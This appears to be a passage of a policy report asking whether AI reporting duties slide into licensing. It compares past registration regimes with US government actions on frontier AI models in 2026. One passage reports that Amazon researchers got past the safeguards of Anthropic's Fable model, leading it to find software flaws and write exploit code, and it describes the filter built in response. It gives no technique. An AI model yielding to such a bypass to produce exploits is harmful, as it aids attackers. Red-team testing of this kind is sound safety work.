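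AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. A Quinnipiac poll from September found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

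These polls are poor evidence about licensing. People who think AI is moving too fast might want reporting, licensing, a ban or just for companies to slow down. Asking whether the government should do more has the same problem, since an audit requirement would satisfy some of the people who answer yes. To find out whether living with a reporting rule makes people want licensing, a pollster would have to describe licensing, ask whether people prefer it to the current rules, and repeat the question in the same words over several years.

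California's reporting duties began in January 2026, and news of the Hugging Face hack and other incidents followed within months, while the models were improving quickly. Any change in opinion between 2025 and late 2026 could have come from the law, the incidents or the new capabilities, and none of these polls can separate their effects. The incidents seem the more likely cause, because they made national news and the start of a filing requirement didn't, but that is a judgment about what people notice.

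Comparing states would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for licensing rose from 50% to 60% in California during 2026, and from 48% to 57% in states without a reporting law. People everywhere heard about the same incidents, so support in California would probably have risen by about 9 points without the law, which leaves about 1 point for the law's effect. This comparison would be more convincing than a national poll, but not conclusive. Californians may have seen more coverage of the hack because OpenAI is a local company, and people in other states may have heard about California's law.

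A survey experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers would tell a random half of participants that large AI developers already have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, then ask everyone about licensing. If those who heard about the law were more supportive of licensing, that would be evidence for an attitude-altering slope. If they were less supportive, that would suggest they see the law as a substitute for licensing. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 4,400 people in each half. However, the experiment would measure only the effect of learning about a law, and Stockholm's residents knew about the congestion charge for years before they came to like it.

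## What became of other registration and reporting regimes

By December 2026, California's reporting duties had been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether they lead to licensing. Other fields have much longer records. Governments have required people to register or report guns, toxic chemicals, dangerous germs, computer files and cryptocurrency businesses, and in some of these fields they later required permission as well.

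Governments often regulate lightly before they regulate heavily, so a search through licensing regimes would usually find that a milder rule came first, but it would miss every mild rule that stayed mild. American laws on interior designers show how much this matters. *Designing Cartels* (Carpenter 2007) found that four states had at some time required interior designers to have a license, and that three of the four (75%) had started with a law that only protected a job title. But of the 21 states it lists as starting with such a law, only those three (14%) had gone on to require a license by 2007. A legislator deciding whether to take the first step needs the 14%, because the 75% leaves out the 18 states where no license had followed.

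### A complete count: interior designers

The *Legislative Map* from CIDQ, which runs the profession's exam, divides interior design laws into two types. Under a title act, anyone may design interiors, but only people who have met certain standards may use a title such as "certified interior designer". A practice act makes registration compulsory for at least some of the work, so it is a form of licensing. A title act differs from a reporting duty, but neither requires anyone to get permission to work.

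Carpenter wrote his study for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that campaigns against licensing. He repeated its main claim, that industry leaders use title laws as a first step toward licensing, in the journal article *Regulation through titling laws* (2008). The 49-page *Rebuttal of the Report by the Institute for Justice Entitled Designing Cartels* (2008), published in the *Journal of Interior Design*, linked the study's focus to the institute's lawsuits against design laws in New Mexico and Texas.

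The labor economist Kleiner (2013), who is less committed to Carpenter's conclusion, broadly agrees with his count. Kleiner compared seven occupations and found that interior design had the fewest states with full licensing, three plus the District of Columbia. He lists California and Indiana as title states from 1990, but Carpenter leaves both out because California's certification was private and Indiana's governor vetoed a title bill in 2007.

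One more state, Oklahoma, has since moved from a title to a license. It converted its title act in 2024, according to CIDQ's *Working Together to Protect the Public* (2024), a timeline of recent laws. A March 2026 list by Lawrence Technological University (2026) sorts the states by type of law, so all 21 can be followed to that date.

| Outcome by March 2026 | States (year of title law, then of license) | Years between the two |
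|---|---|---|
| License still in force | Louisiana (1984, 1999); Oklahoma (2006, 2024) | 15 and 18 |
| License adopted, then ended | Florida (1988, 1994); Alabama (1982, 2001) | 6 and 19 |
| No license | Arkansas, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia, Wisconsin | None after 21 to 43 years |

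Four of the 21 states with title laws, or 19%, went on to require a license. Counting California and Indiana as title-law states would lower the share to 17%. The 21 states spent a combined 612 years under title laws before they either adopted a license or reached 2026, so they adopted licenses at an average rate of about 0.65% a year. At that rate, a state with a title law has about a 6% chance of adopting a license within ten years.

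Oklahoma is a borderline case. CIDQ's *Oklahoma Interior Designers Pass Modernized Practice Rights Legislation* (2024) explains that people there can still call themselves interior designers and need a license only for specified tasks. Without Oklahoma, the share falls back to 14%.

Two of the four licenses didn't last. An Alabama court struck down that state's license in 2004, and the state supreme court agreed in 2007 that its restrictions were "unnecessary and unreasonable". Florida's legislature replaced its license with voluntary registration in 2020, by votes of 38–0 and 103–11, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1193 — Deregulation of Professions and Occupations*. Earlier bills to end the Florida license failed in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to AIA Florida, the state's architects' association.

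### Why some states moved from title to license

Louisiana comes closest to Volokh's small-change slope. Its legislature amended the title act in 1990, 1995 and 1997, with changes such as requiring designers to put a seal on their documents. Only five people testified before the Senate committee on the 1999 amendment, which created the license. Carpenter thinks most of the designers it would affect didn't know about the amendment.

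Alabama's license drew a lot of attention before it passed. Supporters introduced bills every year from 1996 and hired one of the state's most powerful lobbying firms. The license passed in 2001 after a 20-hour legislative battle. During that battle, the chair of the Senate Rules Committee refused to let other bills through until his colleagues approved it.

To estimate the slope effect, we also need to know how often states without a title law adopted a license. Of the 29 states outside Carpenter's 21, only Nevada did, in 1995. That is 3%, compared with 19% of the states with title laws, so the apparent slope effect is 16 percentage points.

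But a common cause could explain much of this gap, as in the invented example of countries hit by a shock. In Carpenter's account, the same design associations lobbied for both kinds of law, and they often wanted the license first. New York's designers tried to get a license in 1979, eleven years before they got a title act. Licensing bills also failed in Oklahoma in 1992 and Missouri in 1994, and both states later passed title acts. Designers often got a title act when they couldn't get a license, so the states with title acts are also the states where designers lobbied hardest.

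Organized opposition mattered too. Kleiner reports that in the 1980s the designers' main association agreed with the architects' association to seek only title acts. The designers withdrew in 1999 and pursued licensing openly, but architects continued to resist. In Minnesota, licensing bills introduced in 2003, 2005 and 2007 never got a hearing, and another failed on a voice vote in 2009.

The national architects' organizations dropped their blanket opposition in 2021, but most states still did not adopt licensing. CIDQ's timeline shows Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa letting registered designers submit certain plans for building permits on their own authority. The change gave them a new privilege without stopping anyone else from working.

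Meanwhile, milder laws kept spreading. Carpenter's 2007 study counted 22 states that regulated interior design. *Alaska Establishes Interior Design Regulation and Independent Practice Rights* (2026), an announcement by the designers' association ASID, counts Alaska as the 31st. Over the same period, only Oklahoma turned a title act into a license. If AI laws followed this pattern, reporting duties would reach many more states before any adopted licensing.

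One weakness of the comparison with AI is that interior designers wanted licenses, partly to compete with architects. Their association had put more than $5 million into state campaigns by 2007. Most AI developers would probably lobby against licensing, which suggests that 19% is too high a base rate for AI. But interior design has never produced anything like the Hugging Face hack, and a frightened public could push a legislature toward licensing much faster than a trade association can.

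### Crypto firms in Britain and the European Union

At the start of 2020, a person could open a cryptocurrency business in Britain without notifying the country's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to Slaughter and May's *Crypto-ing the line*. On January 10, the FCA began supervising crypto firms for money laundering, and exchanges and firms that hold customers' coins had to register. The duty came from a 2018 EU directive. A much broader licensing regime will begin in October 2027, nearly eight years after registration began.

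The British register was a form of licensing from the start, although opponents of reporting could cite it as registration turning into licensing. Its name is misleading, as is that of China's algorithm filings. The FCA's *Cryptoasset firms* tells businesses to register before they start trading, and the regulator approves only those that it considers fit and whose controls it finds adequate. Linklaters' *FCA rejection of crypto firm application shows importance of effective risk assessment* reports that the FCA rejected Zeux, which applied in 2022, because its controls against money laundering were too weak.

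The approval figures confirm this. The first row of the table comes from the FCA, the second from Regulation Tomorrow's *Updated FCA webpage on cryptoasset AML/CTF regime* (2023) and the third from City AM's *FCA goes six months without registering a single crypto firm*. Decided applications include those that firms withdrew.

| Period | Applications decided | Firms registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
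| Received from January 2020 to March 2021 | 43, with 166 still waiting | 4 | 9% |
| 12 months to October 2023 | 79 | 5 | 6% |
| January 2020 to August 2024 | 336 | 47 | 14% |

Some existing firms could keep trading while they waited. The FCA's figures for June 2022 include 106 firms that had held temporary registrations.

Approval later became more common. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that the FCA registered 13 firms in the year to April 2026 and rejected only one, though approval still took an average of 295 days. Investment Week's *FCA crypto registrations more than double ahead of landmark regulatory framework* (2026) reports that most applicants now succeed. A lawyer quoted by City AM suggested that weak applicants may have stopped applying.

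The British register also shows how little courts can protect firms. A firm can challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal, but one that withdraws after learning that its application is likely to fail has no decision to appeal. Financial Planning Today's *Just 14% of crypto applications approved by FCA* reports that applicants had withdrawn 71% of the applications decided since 2020.

Under the new regime, firms will need authorization for activities such as issuing stablecoins and running trading platforms, and will have to meet standards for governance and financial strength. Applications opened on September 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026). Existing firms must apply by February 28, 2027, to be sure they can keep trading while the FCA considers their applications.

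The old register seems to have made this second step only slightly easier. Registered firms must apply again, and the FCA will not accept a registration form as an application for authorization. The FCA's staff gained several years of experience with crypto firms, which probably helped. But the government had other reasons to act. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, leaving customers unable to withdraw billions of dollars, and three months later the British Treasury published plans for a full regime. It had been consulting on parts of one since January 2021.

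The EU's timeline makes it even harder to blame registration for licensing. Member states had to register crypto exchanges and wallet providers by January 2020, but the European Commission was already consulting on a full set of rules for crypto in December 2019. A major reason was Libra, a digital currency that Facebook had announced that June. The Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, known as MiCA, in September 2020. Crypto firms began to need licenses under it in December 2024, with up to 18 more months for existing firms. Licensing came five years after registration, but experience with the registers can't have led to the plan, because the Commission was working on it before the registers were due.

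### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail from a private supplier. Congress responded in April 1996 by ordering controls on the transfer of dangerous biological agents. Rules that took effect in 1997 required laboratories to register with the federal government before sending or receiving any agent on a list of more than 30. A laboratory that had anthrax but never shipped it did not have to register.

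In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Investigators wanted to know which laboratories had the bacterium, but the government had no complete list because it had registered only transfers. In June 2002, six years after the first law, Congress required registration for possession and use as well. The new system is a form of licensing because officials can refuse applicants. The agricultural part of *Public Law 107–188* (2002) directs officials to make sure that applicants have "a lawful purpose", and the system also added security checks on the people who handle the agents.

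The letters were clearly the main cause, but the 1996 law probably affected how quickly Congress acted and what it wrote. In October 2001 the House passed the *Bioterrorism Prevention Act of 2001*, drafted as an amendment to the 1996 law, and a Senate text in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2002* (2001) took the same approach in December. Congress already had a list of agents, an agency with a registration program and a statute to amend, which fits a cost-lowering slope. The first law also had an obvious gap for legislators to fix. This resembles an enforcement-need slope, although the laboratories had not broken any rule by failing to register.

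Congress would probably have regulated possession after the anthrax letters even without the 1996 law, though that law may have saved some months of drafting. Its findings, which govinfo reproduces, already named "the transfer and possession" of dangerous agents as matters for regulation. Legislators had wanted to go further from the beginning, and the letters gave them a reason to do it.

Licensing might not have prevented the attack. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory that worked on anthrax legitimately and would have qualified for approval.

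### Toxic chemicals, Canadian guns and European data

The closest match to an AI reporting law is probably the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and a smaller leak sickened people in West Virginia. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. As with SB 53, a company meets its duty by filing an accurate report, even if the contents are alarming.

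Forty years later, the inventory still doesn't require anyone to get permission. It has grown from about 300 chemicals to roughly 800, and in the late 1990s the agency extended it from manufacturers to power plants, mines and other industries. This growth fits Volokh's equality slope, in which the same duty spreads to similar companies. The agency loosened some of the requirements in 2006, but Congress reversed the change in 2009.

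The reports did influence another law, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The first figures, for 1987, showed about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals going into the air, and members of Congress cited them when debating the amendments. The law tightened the limits on toxic emissions and required many large polluters to get operating permits. An opponent of AI reporting could reasonably count this as partial support for the slope argument. But the permits resembled ones that American water law had required since 1972, and acid rain and smog were bigger reasons for the law than the inventory was. The inventory probably contributed mainly to the limits on toxic emissions.

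Canada created a long-gun registry and later abolished it. After a gunman murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school in 1989, Parliament passed a law in 1995 that required owners to register every rifle and shotgun. The government had expected a net cost of about C$2 million, but in 2002 the auditor general estimated that the whole firearms program would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. The expense helped opponents, who already saw the registry as an insult to farmers and hunters. Parliament abolished it in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy the records, though Quebec later created its own registry. Volokh's three examples of confiscation after registration therefore need to be weighed against a case in which the registry itself was abolished.

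Canada's later experience doesn't clearly support either side. In May 2020, eight years after the registry ended and two weeks after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the federal government banned about 1,500 models of firearm, including many rifles that the registry would have covered. The government no longer had a list of those rifles' owners. This made the ban harder to enforce, which is consistent with Volokh's cost argument, but it didn't prevent the ban. Canada also required gun owners to have a personal license throughout this period, so the registry was never the only control.

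Over several decades, European data protection law moved away from requiring permission. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required organizations to get a permit before they kept computer files on people. A 1995 EU directive instead required organizations to notify a national authority before processing personal data, with exceptions and extra checks for risky uses. The authorities collected huge numbers of routine notices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) abolished the notification duty in 2018, on the grounds that it was burdensome and did not always improve privacy.

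With the GDPR, European legislators concluded that they could regulate more strictly with fewer filings. Organizations now have to keep their own records, assess risky projects and pay fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious violations. They must also consult the authority before starting a project whose high risks they can't reduce, and the authority can forbid it. This suggests that a legislature could drop routine AI reports and put heavier duties on developers of the riskiest models, an outcome that neither side in the debate has discussed much.

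### The limits of a small set

Only the interior design laws provide anything like a base rate. Four moves among 21 states give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 40% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the same national associations lobbied in most of the states, so the states weren't independent.

The other six cases can't show how often registration or reporting rules lead to permission requirements. Three of them did, but that doesn't make the odds even, because the six are well known partly for how they turned out. Many obscure registers have probably stayed unchanged for decades without anyone writing about them. Estimating the slope effect would also require a matching country that faced the same events without the first rule, and none of the six cases has one.

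These few cases are enough to show that a mild rule can become a permission requirement, as in Louisiana, but doesn't have to, as with the Toxics Release Inventory and 17 state title laws. They also give some evidence of how the change happens. No office that could only receive reports gave itself the power to grant permission. Legislators or ministers made that decision, usually prompted by an outside event or backed by an organized industry.

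| Case | First rule | What followed | Time between | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior design, 21 US states | Protected title, 1982–2006 | License in 4 states, since ended in 2; no license in 17 | 6 to 19 years | Industry lobbying for both laws; small changes in Louisiana |
| Crypto, Britain | Registration with power to refuse, 2020 | Full authorization from October 2027 | Almost 8 years | FTX collapse and existing government plans; minor cost savings |
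| Crypto, EU | Registration, 2020 | Licensing under MiCA from December 2024 | 5 years | Libra and plans older than the registers |
| Pathogens, US | Registration for transfers, 1996 | Approval for possession and use, 2002 | 6 years | Anthrax letters; the first law probably sped up the second |
| Toxics Release Inventory, US | Yearly public reports, 1986 | More chemicals and industries; still no permission requirement | None after 40 years | Equality slope within reporting; some influence on the 1990 air law |
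| Long-gun registry, Canada | Registration of rifles and shotguns, 1995 | Abolished in 2012; separate ban on many models in 2020 | 17 years to abolition | High cost and organized opposition; a mass shooting led to the ban |
| Data processing, EU | General duty to notify, 1995 | Abolished in 2018; stricter duties and fines instead | 23 years to abolition | Too many routine notices for too little benefit |

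## From voluntary testing to government approval: the United States in 2026

In the older cases, at least five years passed between a registration rule and a permission requirement. The US government moved much faster in June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of AI models and disclaimed any intention of licensing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. By the end of the month OpenAI was holding back its new model at officials' request.

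The controls are evidence of a slippery slope only if the voluntary program, or some earlier duty to report, helped bring them about. Opponents of reporting duties would have to show this to use the controls as proof that even a voluntary first step leads to licensing.

| Date | Event | Could a developer release a model without official approval? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | President Biden's order requires reports on large training runs | Yes |
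| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing | Yes |
| June 12 to 30 | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not to foreign nationals, and in practice not to anyone |
| June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Yes in law, but OpenAI waited |
| August 3 | The White House completes an unpublished testing framework | Yes in law |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls | Yes |

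### The reporting duty that Trump repealed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the state laws later used. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

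The federal reporting duty therefore lasted less than 15 months and led to no licensing in that time. It had been gone for almost 17 months when the export controls came. This gives us one case for judging the chance of licensing without a reporting law, which slippery slope arguments usually leave out. The case is imperfect because California's SB 53 was in force by then, though Commerce cited nothing in it, and the federal testing center, CAISI, had survived the repeal under a new name.

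### The Sacks objection and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Tech Policy Press noted that some administration officials were already comparing their plans to an "FDA for AI". The FDA decides which drugs Americans may buy, so the comparison implied licensing.

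The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign an order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review could become de facto licensing and help China catch up. This was the slippery slope objection applied to an even milder first step than reporting, since nobody would have had to submit anything.

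Other Trump allies pushed the opposite way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged the president to make testing compulsory. So compulsory testing had influential supporters before the voluntary program existed.

Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners,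 whom developers and officials would choose together. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described the May draft as involving a 90-day window, so the delay in signing seems to have produced a milder order.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3, which covers testing, authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a license, but the disclaimer does not forbid them to require one under another law. Section 5 preserves all existing agency powers. A reader of both sections could have seen on June 2 that developers had no new protection against a license requirement based on an older statute.

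### How Fable went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. The Commerce Department's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

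The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign service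 might find the same weakness that Amazon's researchers had.

Access came back in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos without a license, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and it returned to users worldwide on July 1.

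Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models, to lend them staff and computing power for testing, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.

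Lutnick's letter listed three commitments, including one to inform the government of malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Here a license requirement led to a promise to report, the reverse of the sequence that opponents of reporting predict. But the promise could still lead back to licensing, much as in an enforcement-need slope, because officials would have a stated reason to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to report something important. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to a hearing or appeal.

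### An old power put to a new use

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For authority, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, neither of which concerns AI testing or reporting.

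The letter also needed little agreement within the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place because the law didn't require one. An ordinary license application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The statute was eight years old, but Commerce was using it in a new way. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had concluded that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over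 remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the weakest point in the government's case. Commerce can control the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States, but a person who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make the software a release of technology, the possibility of distillation may not make Fable's answers one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, and Commerce withdrew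 the controls a week later.

This history does include a slippery slope, but it is in export law. Officials started with a licensing system for chips, which already required permission, and stretched it to cover models and then conversations with models.

Officials didn't need the voluntary program to impose the controls. On June 12 its framework and benchmark were still seven weeks from their deadline. The alarming information came from a private company, and the legal power from the 2018 act. CAISI, which is related to the program but older, did matter. Kessler said assessing models' risks was the center's job, and its tests of the new safeguards gave officials grounds for lifting the controls. Without CAISI, Lutnick could have sent the same letter but would have found it harder to judge when Fable was safe enough to return. Voluntary testing therefore probably shortened the shutdown and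 made it easier for officials to run something like a licensing system in the future.

### OpenAI's two-week wait

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI released it to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive,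 Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them.

Voluntary testing clearly contributed to this delay. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, starting before Fable went offline. Without those previews, officials would have had much less reason to ask for a limited release, because they would not have known what GPT-5.6 could do until it was on sale. Their request is an example of the "request to wait" described earlier.

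OpenAI had reason to fear what might happen if it refused. On June 25, Fable had been offline for 13 days and nobody outside the government knew when it would return. Suppose OpenAI expected a 13-day delay if it agreed, and an 18-day forced shutdown if it refused and the government retaliated. (The two episodes actually lasted that long.) If a day of shutdown did as much harm as a day of delay, refusing would be the better choice unless the chance of a shutdown was above 72% (13 divided by 18). But withdrawing a model that customers already rely on does much more damage than launching it late. If a day of shutdown did three times as much harm as a day of delay, OpenAI should agree whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 24%.

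OpenAI may also have agreed because it thought testing was sensible or because it wanted to stay on good terms with the administration. In its announcement, OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### The secret framework and the public accord

The White House said on August 3 that it had met its deadline for the testing framework, but it would not publish the text. Companies that attended a meeting the next day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. During a 30-day government review, the developer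 keeps the model in a high-security environment and limits its employees' access. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt.

This is a waiting period if a developer can release its model after the 30 days whatever officials think of it, but de facto licensing if the developer is expected to wait until officials are satisfied. No one could tell which without reading the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still secret in mid-October.

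The next step leaned toward self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that it isn't legally binding. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also pledged to keep their systems from hacking into other systems, and that Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

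These commitments are voluntary, so no law would stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit, but the accord mentions future "laws or regulations". Sacks, who had warned about voluntary review in May, praised the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### Whether this was licensing

The administration denies that it has licensed anything. When OpenAI got what the press called a green light, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). King & Spalding reported that, around the time of the June order, the White House had posted that it was not conducting any oversight of AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. An unnamed source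 told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because its abilities were similar to Mythos's, not because they wanted to intervene more in general.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, takes the opposite view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. The group leans Democratic and is criticizing a Republican president, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who later went to OpenAI, has also called the system de facto licensing, as has the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. CSIS described the June order as light-touch, but that was before the export controls.

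Both sides are partly right because they describe different things. The controls on Fable legally required a license, though only for foreign access. The developer of GPT-5.6 didn't legally need permission to release it but waited for approval anyway, which fits the definition of de facto licensing. However, one two-week wait doesn't yet establish a general practice. A better test would be whether a developer could ignore a request to wait, or skip the August framework, without consequences.

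Kessler's testimony suggests that a developer shouldn't count on that. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. In effect, the government can use export law to penalize a company that doesn't follow the voluntary program. Kessler's answer is the clearest support for Sacks' warning in anything officials said in 2026.

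### Testing the mechanisms

The Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes give different answers about the mechanisms from earlier sections.

| Mechanism | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed baseline | None visible; the voluntary framework did not exist yet | After the shutdown of Fable, a short delay may have looked mild |
| Lower enforcement costs | CAISI helped officials decide when to lift the controls | CAISI's staff and methods made a quick review possible |
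| Failed or alarming reports | Amazon's finding was alarming, but no law had required a report | OpenAI's voluntary previews revealed the model's abilities |
| Mission creep | An export-control bureau extended its power from chips to models | White House offices made the request, not the testing center |
| Political attitudes | No sign of public pressure; officials acted by private letter | No sign of public pressure |

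The best argument for a slippery slope is how quickly a power appeared after it had been disclaimed. If a written promise not to license models can lose its practical value in ten days, few developers will be reassured by a similar promise in a reporting bill. But the speed also makes it less likely that the promise or the program caused what followed, because agencies need time to hire staff and develop habits, and voters need time to get used to a rule. The change in those ten days was that Anthropic released a powerful model and Amazon found a weakness in it.

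Officials' alarm in April over Mythos's hacking ability explains more, as the common cause of the June order, the export controls and the request to OpenAI. The milder step would have come before the stricter one even without influencing it, as in the invented countries that suffered a shock.

The administration's hostility to Anthropic may be another cause. According to the Center for American Progress, the company and the Defense Department began fighting in February, and officials tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. This fight could explain why Commerce gave the company 90 minutes instead of a week. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because the White House soon asked for limits on an OpenAI model too, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

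Public opinion seems to have mattered more to the accord than to the controls. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the September signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The administration responded to these concerns with voluntary audits.

The improvised controls could also lead to licensing. A company that would rather have no controls may still support a licensing law with clear criteria and a right of appeal if the alternative is secret letters. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, though it had taken that position before the shutdown. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. If Congress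 passes such a law, part of the pressure for it will have come from the improvised controls, which did not result from a reporting law.

### Whether settled rules would have prevented the improvisation

Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted something like the Fable shutdown 17 days before it happened. They argued that opponents of the May order were choosing "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later over considered rules now. They wrote that without an orderly process, a serious cyber threat would leave the country with whatever a White House under pressure could put together quickly. Ball had called this alternative, in which officials get access to models through back channels and set terms case by case, "opaque and essentially lawless".

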